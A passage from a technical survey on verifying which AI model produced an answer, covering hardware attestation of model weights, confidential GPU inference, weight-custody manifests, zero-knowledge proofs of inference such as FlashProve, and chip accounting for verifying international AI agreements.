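The hash check on the weights matters most for identifying a model, but it is easy to leave out because the processor doesn't do it automatically. AMD's launch measurement covers the firmware, the core of the operating system, its start-up settings and the initial state of the processor. It doesn't cover files read from disk or code downloaded after launch. A large model's weights are usually loaded after launch too, so a provider could send a valid report for well-known serving software and then load a smaller model into it.

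Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from attested machines, closes this gap by putting a hash of the weights into the start-up settings. Its tool, Modelwrap, cuts the model's files into four-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until a single 32-byte root hash remains. The processor measures the root hash along with the other settings, so the report covers the weights before the machine has read any of them. As the serving software reads each block, dm-verity, a part of Linux, checks it against the root hash, and the read fails if the block has changed.

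Tinfoil checks every read because a hostile host could pass a one-time check and then alter the disk. The company has to prepare a model's package only once, which took 13 minutes and 25 seconds for Kimi K2, an open model whose files take up 554 gigabytes. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with the checks on. The model then answers at full speed because its weights are already in the graphics processor's memory.

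*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) uses a simpler arrangement. The measured software contains a list of expected hashes, and a loader compares the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration with the list before it lets vLLM start. Hashing large files on an ordinary processor is slow, though. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, which has only 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds. They moved the hashing to the graphics processor, which made checking models up to 269 times as fast and let them check the weights as they arrived in its memory.

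Hashing the files doesn't fully establish the precision at which the model runs, because some serving software can read the correct 16-bit files and then round the weights itself. The verifier therefore also needs the start-up command in the measurement, and *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* includes it.

### Protecting a model too big for one chip

Large models run on graphics processors, so protecting the main processor alone would leave the weights and prompts exposed during most of the computation. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips have a confidential mode in which the chip produces its own signed report, encrypts its traffic with the main processor, and blocks outside access to its memory. The verifier has to check both processors' reports, or check that the attested software does so. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, the serving software does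 not start until the graphics processor has passed this check, so users don't examine that report themselves.

One protected chip isn't enough for Kimi K2, whose files need at least four Nvidia B200s, each with 183 gigabytes of usable memory. The previous generation of hardware protected a group of chips by assigning the whole group to one customer. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested the newer B300 hardware, which can divide eight connected chips among several customers and still keep them isolated. The host runs the software that controls the switches between the chips, and Yin and Wang found that the customer's reports don't yet cover that software or the routes it has set up.

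Measurements of how much confidential mode slows a model vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that Nvidia's H100 processed 4% to 8% fewer tokens per second in confidential mode, and that the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend on the H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured a larger loss on a rented machine. Mistral 7B fell from 1,459 tokens per second to 1,239, or 15%, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 17%. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed.) The first token took 22% to 28% longer to arrive.

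On the B300, Yin and Wang measured speed losses of 13% to 27%, although the chip did its arithmetic at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown came from moving data between the two protected areas. Each transfer adds a fixed delay of about a third of a millisecond, and serving software makes many small transfers that are meant to overlap but run one at a time under protection. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test. The exact percentages deserve some caution because they come mostly from single runs and Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells attested inference.

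*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the lowest performance losses, at 1% to 3% on the B200 with well-configured software. With some standard set-ups, the loss was 30% to 40%. A competent provider can probably keep the slowdown small enough that speed is no longer a good reason to refuse.

### What a stranger needs before the report means anything

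A report contains a hash, which is useful only if the verifier knows what the hash should be. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how to get the expected value. If the software is open source, the verifier can build it and compute the hash. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that compiling the same source always produces exactly the same file. Even a timestamp inside the program can make the hashes differ. If the source is closed but the compiled program is public, the verifier can hash the program directly.

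The procedure is similar for publicly available weights. Tinfoil's customers can download the named version of a model from Hugging Face, run Modelwrap on it and compare the root hash with the one in the report. They don't need a graphics processor for this.

When a model is closed, the verifier has to rely on a hash from the developer and can't check it. Imamura points out that the verifier then learns only that something with this hash is running. If the hash stays the same from month to month, the weights haven't changed, which is more than customers of most closed models can confirm. But the developer could have attached the name of its best model to the hash of a cheaper one from the start.

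Imamura proposes a partial remedy. The developer puts its secret files into a protected environment that runs an open auditing program, and the processor signs a report linking the files' hash to the audit's results. A customer who later sees that hash in a service's report knows that the service runs the files that produced those results. Imamura's working example checks a short Python script for security flaws, but the design also accepts a model's weights. In principle, a regulator could use the design to confirm that a deployed model is the one that was tested for safety. The developer could still run many audits and show only the good results, so the regulator would have to say in advance which audit it wants.

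### Releasing the weights only to approved software

Attestation is also useful to developers, because a company that lets a customer or a cloud host run its closed model risks having the weights stolen. The company can encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an arrangement in which the developer checks the environment before releasing the key and the user checks it before sending any data.

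The Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification that hasn't reached version 1.0, would standardise the developer's side. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (September 2026) describes the manifest as a document that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the serving software allowed to use them. It is signed by the model's builder and by the custodian, who runs the service that holds the model key. When a machine requests the key, the service sends it a single-use random number. The machine returns an attestation containing that number and a temporary encryption key. If the measurement of the machine's serving software is on the list, the service encrypts the model key so that only that machine can decrypt it. The machine must renew its permission regularly, and if the permission lapses, it must stop serving the model and erase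 the model key.

The foundation's example made two requests under the same manifest. The request with the approved measurement received the key, while one from a modified version of the serving software was refused with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". Both attestations were synthetic and the key was a placeholder, so the example tests the decision rule but not the hardware. The project's 91 self-tests don't cover the cryptographic check of a graphics processor either. Approved software can also still be unsafe after attestation, for example if it has a function that exports the weights.

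A manifest like this shows the developer where the weights went, but it doesn't show the customer which model replied. A host could unlock the genuine weights on an approved machine and send the customer's requests to a different machine. The customer still needs a report from the machine at the other end of the connection.

### Who offers attested inference

*Beyond Training* (2026) examined documentation dated May 22, 2026 and found no attested inference in the standard interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock. Google and Amazon rent out protected machines on which a customer can build an attested service, but their own model interfaces don't return an attestation report. *Beyond Training* attributes the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology. Missing technology may still explain some of the gap, because Song points out that this kind of attestation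 doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference in which a key server checks whether a machine can be trusted with data. This helps Anthropic control its own machines. The company says it is exploring versions in which other parties would check the code and run their own key servers, which an outside verifier would need.

Microsoft's Azure service goes further by running a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishing a policy that names the approved versions of the model, serving software and system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

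Cohere, which develops its own models, offers an attested service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that a program on the customer's side checks the reports before it sends anything, and that the code is open and reproducible. On AMD machines the program checks the processor's evidence itself, and on Intel machines it relies on a signed verdict from Intel. The measured items listed include the firmware, the operating system kernel, the inference software, the rules for what may run and the graphics driver, but the list doesn't mention a hash of the weights. The software package may contain or check the weights, in which case its own hash would cover them, but a customer who wants to confirm the model would need to ask Cohere whether it does.

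Tinfoil has the clearest answer for open models, because its reports cover the weights through the root hash. Phala's *Confidential AI Models* also offers open models, with an attestation report and a signed receipt for each response. But in May 2026 the comparison site *Is private inference real yet?* gave the Phala models sold through RedPill its lowest rating. Their software let the operator log in from outside. The measurement covered the login, so the report was accurate, but a customer who compared hashes without reading the source would have accepted a machine that its operator could enter. The site rated NEAR AI one stage higher, partly because NEAR AI records every change to its software's hash on a public blockchain.

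Phala also lists Claude Opus 4.8, a closed Anthropic model, with the label "Intel TDX", the name of Intel's protection for virtual machines. The listing contains no claim that anyone has attested Claude's weights. Unless Anthropic has given Phala a copy, which seems unlikely, the attestation can cover only the software that forwards the customer's request.

Apple uses attestation for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from its devices and now also runs on Google Cloud hardware. That hardware combines Intel's and Nvidia's protections with a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the service's transparency guarantees cover everything from the firmware to the application. Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, but *OpenPcc* (2026) describes its assurances as difficult to verify.

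### The trust that remains

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the company that made the processor. Anyone who had AMD's root key or obtained the secrets inside a chip could certify a false report. *AMD SEV-SNP* cites a 2026 case in which researchers used software alone to recover the secret behind the signing keys of one AMD processor generation. They could then forge reports for any firmware version on the affected chips. A patch now blocks the original attack, but a cautious verifier might still refuse reports from that generation.

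The design also depends on nobody with physical access attacking the machine. Researchers have published physical attacks on this kind of hardware, and AMD does not claim that its design stops invasive ones. The assumption is reasonable for a customer who rents a protected machine from a large cloud company and worries about a curious administrator. It is much weaker in an investigation of a provider with its own data centre, because the suspect then usually owns the machine and can open the case, replace parts and take as long as it likes.

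A verifier can reduce this risk by finding out where the chip is. AMD's reports can include an identifier unique to the chip, which the verifier could compare with a list of machines in a data centre that the provider doesn't control. Apple similarly keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in its service, which nobody can alter undetected. For the most sensitive components, it also requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, so that one stolen key isn't enough to defeat the check. But AMD also lets cloud companies sign reports with a key that hides which chip produced them. Proposals for monitoring devices that an outside party would attach to the chips address the same problem.

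### From a machine to one answer

A customer who carries out all the steps and then receives an answer over the encrypted channel knows that it came from a machine that started with the measured software, and that this software could load only the committed weights. The customer also needs to know that the software doesn't forward requests to another model, and someone has to read the source to establish that. The measurement covers the machine only at start-up, so it wouldn't show that an attacker had broken into the software afterwards.

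Showing this to somebody else is harder, because the customer can trust an encrypted channel while using it, but a saved transcript carries no signature and the customer could have edited it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) solves this with three linked statements, each signed by the protected environment and containing the verifier's nonce. The first gives the hash of the weights, which the environment computes once at start-up. The second commits to the inputs before the model runs. The third ties both to the system prompt and the output, so changing a word of the answer invalidates the signature.

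Song dismisses an ordinary signed receipt as a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. A receipt is stronger evidence if the signing key exists only inside the attested environment, because the provider then can't sign an answer that came from elsewhere. *Beyond Training* found that no major provider offered certificates of this kind and judged that they still needed research and development. Anthropic and Google do sign some of their models' reasoning, but only so that their own systems can recognise it later.

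A signed answer can still be wrong or harmful, because the signature shows only where the answer came from. It also does not show what other customers received. In the case of the assistant that recommended a fraudulent product, a signature would have let the regulator link the saved transcript to the exact set of weights that produced it, even after the provider had updated the service. The regulator could have tested those weights only if somebody had kept the file.

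## Proving an answer cryptographically

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from one exact set of weights without requiring anyone to trust a chip maker. The proof is a file that anyone can check on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. However, the provider still has to cooperate, and producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer.

The process has four steps:

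1. Before it answers any requests, the provider publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. A customer sends a prompt, and the provider runs the model and returns an answer.
3. The provider goes back over the calculation and produces a proof that the committed weights turn this prompt into this answer.
4. The verifier gives the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof to a checking program, which accepts or rejects them.

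A proof system is sound if a provider has only a negligible chance of getting a false proof accepted, and complete if honest providers' proofs pass. A sound and complete proof therefore verifies a single answer as reliably as a statistical test with a power of nearly 100% and a false-positive rate of nearly zero. The third property, zero knowledge, keeps the weights hidden.

### Committing to the weights

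A plain SHA-256 hash would also bind the provider to its weights, but a verifier needs the whole file to check anything against it. The commitments in these proofs let the provider reveal selected pieces of the data and show that they are part of the committed data, which cryptographers call opening the commitment.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes two main ways to build such a commitment, one that uses elliptic curves and one that needs only hash functions. In the hash version, the provider first lengthens the list of weights with an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a scratched disc play. It then reduces the pieces to a single root hash, as Tinfoil does with a model's files.

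The code matters because the verifier checks only a few entries. Suppose any two different sets of weights produce stretched lists that differ in at least half of their entries. A provider that swaps in other weights then has at most a 50% chance of passing each random check, and at most about one chance in a trillion of passing 40. Without the code, a provider that changed one weight in 400 billion would almost certainly go undetected.

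### From decimals to whole numbers

Language models calculate with rounded decimals, but these proofs use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. Each step has exactly one correct result, so the proof doesn't have to allow for rounding differences between machines.

The provider therefore has to convert the model first. Take a weight of 0.52 and an input of 1.20. Multiplying both by 100 gives 52 and 120, whose product is 6,240. To return to the original scale, the provider divides by 100 and rounds down to 62, which stands for 0.62 instead of the exact 0.624. It proves this step by showing that

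$$6240 = 100 \times 62 + 40$$

and that the remainder, 40, lies between 0 and 99.

Some parts of a network, such as exponentials, are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. The provider instead commits in advance to a table of permitted input-output pairs for these parts, then proves that every pair in its calculation appears in the table. The tables only approximate the original functions, but in six tests of *NanoZK* they raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001.

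### Checking a matrix without redoing the work

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying inputs by large matrices of weights. The sum-check protocol lets a verifier confirm the result of a long sum without adding it up. A very small matrix shows how it works:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}5\\6\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wx=\begin{pmatrix}16\\39\end{pmatrix}$$

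The verifier knows the input $x$ and the provider's claimed outputs, 16 and 39, but not the weights $W$. It picks a random number $r$ and mixes the two outputs into one, $(1-r)\cdot 16 + r\cdot 39$. If $r=3$, the result is 85. Mixing the rows of $W$ in the same way gives the row $(5, 10)$, so the provider has to show that $5\cdot 5 + 10\cdot 6 = 85$.

The provider writes the mixed weights as a straight line, $5+5t$, which equals 5 at $t=0$ and 10 at $t=1$. It does the same for the inputs, $5+t$, and multiplies the two lines:

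$$g(t)=(5+5t)(5+t)=25+30t+5t^2$$

The provider sends the verifier the coefficients 25, 30 and 5. The verifier checks that $g(0)+g(1)=25+60=85$, picks another random number, say $t=2$, and computes $g(2)=105$. It computes the input line's value itself, which is $5+2=7$. For the other line's value, it asks the provider to open the commitment at the matching mixture of weights, which gives 15. Since $7\cdot 15=105$, the check passes.

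Suppose the provider ran a cheaper model and claims that the output was 16 and 40. The mixed value becomes 88, so the provider must send a false polynomial that adds up to 88, for example $25+33t+5t^2$. At $t=2$ this gives 111, while the committed weights still give 105, so the verifier rejects the proof. Two different quadratic curves meet at no more than two points, so the provider goes undetected only if the verifier picks one of them. Including the small risk from the mixing step, the chance that a false proof passes is at most $3/p$, where $p$ is the number of values the verifier can choose from. With two billion values, that is about one in 700 million, and real systems can draw from a much larger range.

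The protocol is unnecessary for a two-by-two matrix but useful for large ones, because each round halves the number of terms. A sum over 4,096 inputs takes only 12 rounds, even though a square matrix of that width holds 16.8 million weights. Checking a whole network takes a chain of sum-checks that turns the claim about each layer's output into a claim about its input, until the chain reaches the prompt. Zero-knowledge versions also mask the numbers the prover sends, because values like 25, 30 and 15 would otherwise leak information about the weights.

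In the example, the verifier sends random numbers, called challenges, as the proof goes along. To avoid this back-and-forth, the provider can derive each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far. It can't change an earlier number it sent to suit a later challenge, because that would alter the challenge too. The proof is then a self-contained file, and the short, zero-knowledge kind is called a zkSNARK.

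### Two years of falling costs

Proving a calculation takes much more computation than performing it. Xia and colleagues point out that the proof has to account for every intermediate value as well as the weights. Its arithmetic is also poorly suited to graphics processors, because their fastest circuits handle short, imprecise numbers.

In 2024, zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. A year later, zkGPT took 21.8 seconds for one pass of the much smaller GPT-2, on a server without a graphics processor. One pass produces one new token, so a provider proving a long reply this way would have to repeat much of the work for every token. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) removes this repetition by proving all the tokens of a reply together.

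Other researchers have divided the proving work into parts or reused its results. *NanoZK* gives each layer its own proof and links the layers with a chain of hashes, so a provider can prove many layers at once. The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes how a provider can produce a proof for a weight matrix once and reuse that proof for later requests.

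VerInf, an open-source system, worked on a far larger model, the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, but its proofs were impractical. Proving 1,000 tokens took about 14.3 hours on a small Nvidia DGX Spark machine and produced a 93.6-gigabyte file. Checking the file took another 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores, so the customer would have spent longer checking the proof than the provider spent producing it.

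| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | One A100 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | About 1.5 | Server without a graphics processor |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 2.9 | Server without a graphics processor |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 0.02 | One DGX Spark |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 | One H100 |

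The rows aren't directly comparable because the systems differ in hardware, precision and security level, but FlashProve's lead is too large for hardware alone to explain. Maverick uses about 17 billion of its weights for each token, slightly more than the whole model zkLLM proves, yet FlashProve proves about 43 times as many tokens per second as zkLLM.

In August 2026, the Israeli company Attestable announced a similar speed, 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* noted that, as of August 12, the company had neither named its proof system nor published anything that would let others repeat the benchmark. Outsiders therefore could not check the system's soundness, without which its speed is worthless.

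Views of the field have had to change quickly. In February 2026, Pal and colleagues wrote that zero-knowledge proofs for language models were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In June, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still classed DeepProve and similar systems as early-stage infrastructure. A summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, however, called real-time proofs for frontier models "increasingly plausible" in the coming years.

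### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team released FlashProve on November 2, 2026, with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two main reasons for building it: a routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the text on its way to the user.

For Maverick, committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes on one H100. The customer downloads about 6.5 megabytes once, and the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The number of requests is probably limited because each proof opens a few more places in the stretched weights, using up some of the masking that hides them.

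The provider sends its reply immediately and proves it later, on separate hardware. It reruns the request, records every multiplication, rounding step and non-linear function, and builds a proof from the record. According to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (Yang, 2026), each proof involves about 2,000 sum-checks. The proof's security depends on the BLAKE2 hash function rather than elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break.

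Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In each mixture layer, a small component called the router sends each token to one of 128 groups of weights, called experts, and one further expert handles every token. FlashProve avoids most of the work by proving only the computation of the experts that ran. It must also prove that the router chose the right expert, since a provider could otherwise use any of them. The verifier learns that the choice was correct but not which expert was chosen. The model's architecture stays public.

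The weights take up 232 gigabytes, so the program keeps them in the computer's main memory and feeds them to the graphics processor in segments. Loading them is slow, so proving several requests together takes less time per request. *17秒验明AI“真身”* (凤凰网 [ifeng], 2026), a detailed Chinese news report on Anthropic's technical report, gives the time for a single request as 58 seconds. A batch of 24 took about 223 seconds, or just over nine seconds each. A batch of 64 was slightly faster, at 123 tokens per second, but *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) notes that batches of that size were unreliable on an 80-gigabyte processor.

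Each proof in these tests covers a 1,024-token request and is 18.78 megabytes. Checking it takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports 21 seconds with a single thread, so a customer with an ordinary laptop would wait only slightly longer.

The provider has to do the extra computation. For a batch of 24, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same requests in vLLM, and about 94 times as much when vLLM was at the heaviest load tested. These figures compare proving with prefill, the stage in which a model reads text it already has. The overhead would probably be lower for a service that writes long replies, because generating text is slower than reading it.

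### What each proof covers

The headline speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the window, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only one output token, the first after the prompt. That is much too little to identify which model produced a reply, because many models would begin with the same word and a provider could use a cheaper model to generate the rest.

Checking every reply token seems to add almost no proving time, as ifeng reports that the researchers couldn't measure any difference. Reply tokens made up only part of each window, so the speed counting only those was about 39 tokens per second. A verifier should insist that the whole reply be checked and use that speed to estimate proving time.

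FlashProve's 1,024-token window is a harder limit, since it has to hold both the prompt and the reply. Frontier models accept hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens. A long system prompt could fill FlashProve's window on its own, and a coding agent's record would far exceed it.

The proof also concerns a somewhat different model from the one a customer would normally use. The researchers took a 4-bit copy of Maverick that a third party had published and converted it to integer arithmetic. FlashProve shows that a particular token received the highest score from this integer model. Most chat services use decimals and random sampling. In Anthropic's example, the ordinary model's output gives a boiling time of seven minutes, while the integer model's gives eight. A verifier can't immediately tell whether such a mismatch means someone tampered with the answer.

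A provider could avoid the problem by serving the integer model and always choosing its most likely token, but customers would have to accept that change. Otherwise the verifier has to tolerate some failed proofs, which integer proofs were supposed to make unnecessary, and a dishonest provider can blame its own failures on arithmetic.

Song regards this as a basic flaw, because an honest provider will sometimes be unable to prove an answer it gave. Whether a proof is possible also depends on hidden activations, so every refusal leaks a little information about the model. Song's alternative, FlashProve-Next, does not change the serving software and records the decimal calculation as it happens. It then checks random blocks of the calculation, each from its own recorded inputs, so rounding errors do not build up. The check accepted all of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix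 arithmetic from five models.

One FlashProve-Next proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model by current standards, took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, and the zero-knowledge proof for the newest version is unfinished. Song estimates that a provider could design a calculation that passes the checks while skipping about 70% of the work of processing the prompt. Nobody has measured how badly this would damage the answers. Song excludes the attack as too exotic, which is reasonable for a provider with modest skills but less so for a determined one.

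### How far to trust the code

A mathematical proof of soundness helps only if the software correctly implements the mathematics. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove the protocol's soundness, completeness and zero knowledge. The team also wrote a slow checking program in Lean, which accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. A faster program in C++ gave the same result on every test proof.

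According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. AI wrote the fast code from the Lean description, and nobody has yet proved that the two are equivalent. The proof of zero knowledge also covers only requests handled one at a time, while the headline speed depends on processing them in batches.

These gaps put different people at risk. A mistake in the provider's program could reveal part of the weights, but it shouldn't make a correct checking program accept a false answer. A mistake in the fast checking program might make it accept one. Someone who needs to rely on one important proof can reduce that risk by also running the slow program.

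Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic described the release as "intermediate progress". Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve.

### What a million tokens would cost

One use that Anthropic suggests is for a developer to prove that a model spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a software update and found none. A million tokens fill about 977 requests of 1,024 tokens each. At the measured rates, the costs are

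$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{110} \approx 9{,}090\ \text{seconds} \approx 2.5\ \text{GPU-hours to prove},$$

$$977 \times 18.78\ \text{MB} \approx 18.3\ \text{GB of proofs},$$

$$977 \times 17\ \text{seconds} \approx 4.6\ \text{hours to check}.$$

Dividing the proving time by 94 or 72 gives 97 or 126 seconds of GPU time for just reading the same tokens. The total also includes the prompts. At 39.1 reply tokens per second, proving a million tokens of the model's own writing takes about 7.1 GPU-hours.

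Proving an answer cryptographically is practical for an occasional important claim but not for every answer from a chatbot with millions of users. A provider that has committed to all its answers could instead prove a random sample. Under the spot-check formula for numerical records, checking 299 requests gives a 95% chance of catching a provider that falsifies 1% of its answers, and 29 are enough if it falsifies 10%.

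| What the provider proves | GPU time to prove | Size of proofs | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 1 million tokens | 2.5 hours | 18.3 GB | 4.6 hours |
| 29 requests from 1 million tokens | 4.5 minutes | 0.5 GB | 8 minutes |
| All of 1 billion tokens | 2,525 hours | 18.3 TB | 4,612 hours |
| 299 requests from 1 billion tokens | 46 minutes | 5.6 GB | 85 minutes |

The last row is the most encouraging. Proving 299 requests would add between 2% and 3% to the GPU time needed to read the billion tokens, which is less than many measured slowdowns from confidential hardware. Sampling makes the overhead tolerable even for a large service, and the remaining obstacles are the short window and the mismatch with ordinary inference.

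A sample provides little evidence about any one answer, and an investigator usually cares about a particular one. A provider that has kept the weights, their commitment and the full input could prove a disputed answer months later. This takes less computation than proving every answer in advance, and the provider can't know when it gives an answer whether somebody will challenge it.

The arrangement works only if the provider has signed its answers. Otherwise a customer could demand a proof for an edited transcript, and the provider could deny that a genuine transcript was its own. A valid proof would settle the dispute, but a failed or missing proof wouldn't show who was lying.

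### Which model did the provider commit to?

A valid proof doesn't show which model the committed weights belong to. As with an attested hash, a developer could pass off a weaker model as its best one. If the weights are public, anyone can in principle recompute the commitment from them, as long as the developer discloses any random numbers it mixed in.

Evaluators can ask for proofs during their own tests. If the answers they test and the answers customers receive have proofs under the same commitment, the same weights produced both. In *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) combine proofs over a whole dataset into a certificate that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score. Xia and colleagues describe a related system, zkLLMPoT, in which the auditor chooses the inputs. Proving the operations zkLLMPoT covers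 took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

For now, cryptographic proof suits short questions better than serious safety tests, which may follow an agent through hours of work. The evaluators also tested more than the weights. FlashProve's verifier needs the full input, so a provider with a secret system prompt would have to disclose it before a customer could check anything. Song's design instead commits to the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens along with the weights, so a customer could confirm, without reading the instructions, that they haven't changed.

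Someone also has to vouch for the commitment, and Sizov explains that labs would need to publish one for every model they release. This works well when the suspect is a reseller, because the customer takes the commitment from the developer's site and the reseller can't pass off another model's answers as matching it. But a reseller of a closed model doesn't have the weights, so the developer has to produce the proofs.

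A dishonest developer could show one commitment to a regulator and another to the public, and both would verify. A public log that nobody can alter unnoticed would prevent this, because everyone could see which commitment belonged to which model and when it changed.

A proof also covers only the request it came with, so a provider can still send other customers unproven answers from a cheaper model. Randomly sampling requests from all customers would deal with this, but the provider would need to commit to a complete list of requests, and a single customer can't tell whether the list is complete. Customers could check the list for their own requests, and the provider would find it hard to explain any omission they found.

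Completeness is even harder to prove when a regulator wants to know what else a company is doing. One proposal would require companies to use certain hardware for inference rather than for training more powerful models. FlashProve could prove that the declared inference took place, but ifeng notes that such proofs can't rule out that the company was training other models at the same time.

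## Looking for models that were never declared

A provider can prove that every answer it showed a verifier came from model A, and still run model B on machines the verifier doesn't know about. One valid proof is enough to show that an answer came from A, but showing that the provider runs only A requires ruling out other models on all its machines. More proofs of A's answers can't do that, because B's answers are never submitted for checking.

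Customers seldom need to know that a provider is running no undeclared models, but regulators and governments may. If two rival states agree to run only models that have passed certain safety tests, or a regulator sets the same rule for a company, the verifier has to rule out an untested model running in another building, or on the declared machines at night. The provider might be a government working with all its companies. The most it can offer is an account of all its relevant computing that leaves too little capacity unexplained to run an untested model.

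### Inspecting a drone

In 2021, Mittelsteadt asked whether AI could control a particular function of a military machine, such as a drone's decision to fire. Mittelsteadt gives three reasons why software is hard to inspect. First, the code is long, and even good engineers can't read the parts that machine learning produced. Second, a running AI program leaves no visible sign. Third, its owner wants to keep it secret. To rule out a hidden program, an inspector would have to read everything, which no military is likely to allow.

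He proposed opening only some parts of the machine to inspectors. The weapons-release system would be an open "verification zone", while the operating system and other secret parts would be closed "quarantine zones". Inspectors would assume that every closed part contained AI until shown otherwise, then trace where the weapons system's commands came from. If a command could come from a closed part, they couldn't confirm that a human was in control. A short program between the zones, called a checkpoint, would filter commands and give inspectors much less code to read.

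Inspectors could also look for AI chips, which is quicker and reveals less. But ordinary processors can run AI too, usually more slowly, so a drone without an AI chip may still have AI on board.

An owner could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. Mittelsteadt therefore imagined a sensor that would learn a machine's normal electromagnetic emissions and report unfamiliar ones. Research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had detected malware this way more than 99% of the time. Nobody had built such a sensor for AI, and ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers can change the readings.

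Looking for AI chips doesn't help to find undeclared models in a data centre that is full of those chips. The rule about closed parts is more useful, and current designs apply much the same rule to unexplained computing time.

### Accounting for the chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain why computing is the thing to count. Electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space. They divide the verifier's work into four tasks:

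- confirm that the declared work happened as declared;
- confirm that it followed the rules;
- look for undeclared work on known machines;
- look for machines that nobody declared.

A provider that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so even a perfect check of the declared models does little to prevent cheating if nobody is looking for hidden machines.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to locate AI chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, and could start immediately. Alternatively, chips could report their own location, which a verifier would check by timing their responses to servers around the world. This method needs new chips or an added processor, and a provider that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Scher and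 Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips, while a developer can spread its training over many small sites.

Once the verifier knows how many chips there are, the rest is subtraction. Let $C$ be the number of chip-hours available in a period and $D$ the number that went into declared work the verifier has confirmed. The unexplained remainder is

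$$U = C - D.$$

If breaking the rule takes at least $V$ chip-hours and the number of unconfirmed chip-hours, $U$, is less than $V$, nobody broke it on those machines. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier confirms 6.5 million, the other 700,000 are equivalent to about 970 chips running all month. That may be too few to train a leading model, but it is plenty for running an existing one.

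The provider can also exaggerate how long its declared work took. If it overstates the 6.5 million hours by 10%, it hides roughly another 600,000 hours. The verifier therefore needs to know how fast the work should have run on those chips, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They suggest using power meters and similar sensors to estimate a data centre's total computing, then checking whether the declared work adds up to that amount.

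Detecting undeclared models depends heavily on the size of $V$. Baker and colleagues aim to detect the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and Scher and Thiergart's main example is a ban on large training runs. A rule about which models may run is much harder to check, because running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips.

One of the simpler proposals, from Scher and Thiergart, is to limit how much data can pass in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still send text to users but couldn't efficiently join others in a large training run, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. The limit wouldn't help against a secret chatbot, because it deliberately lets enough data through for text.

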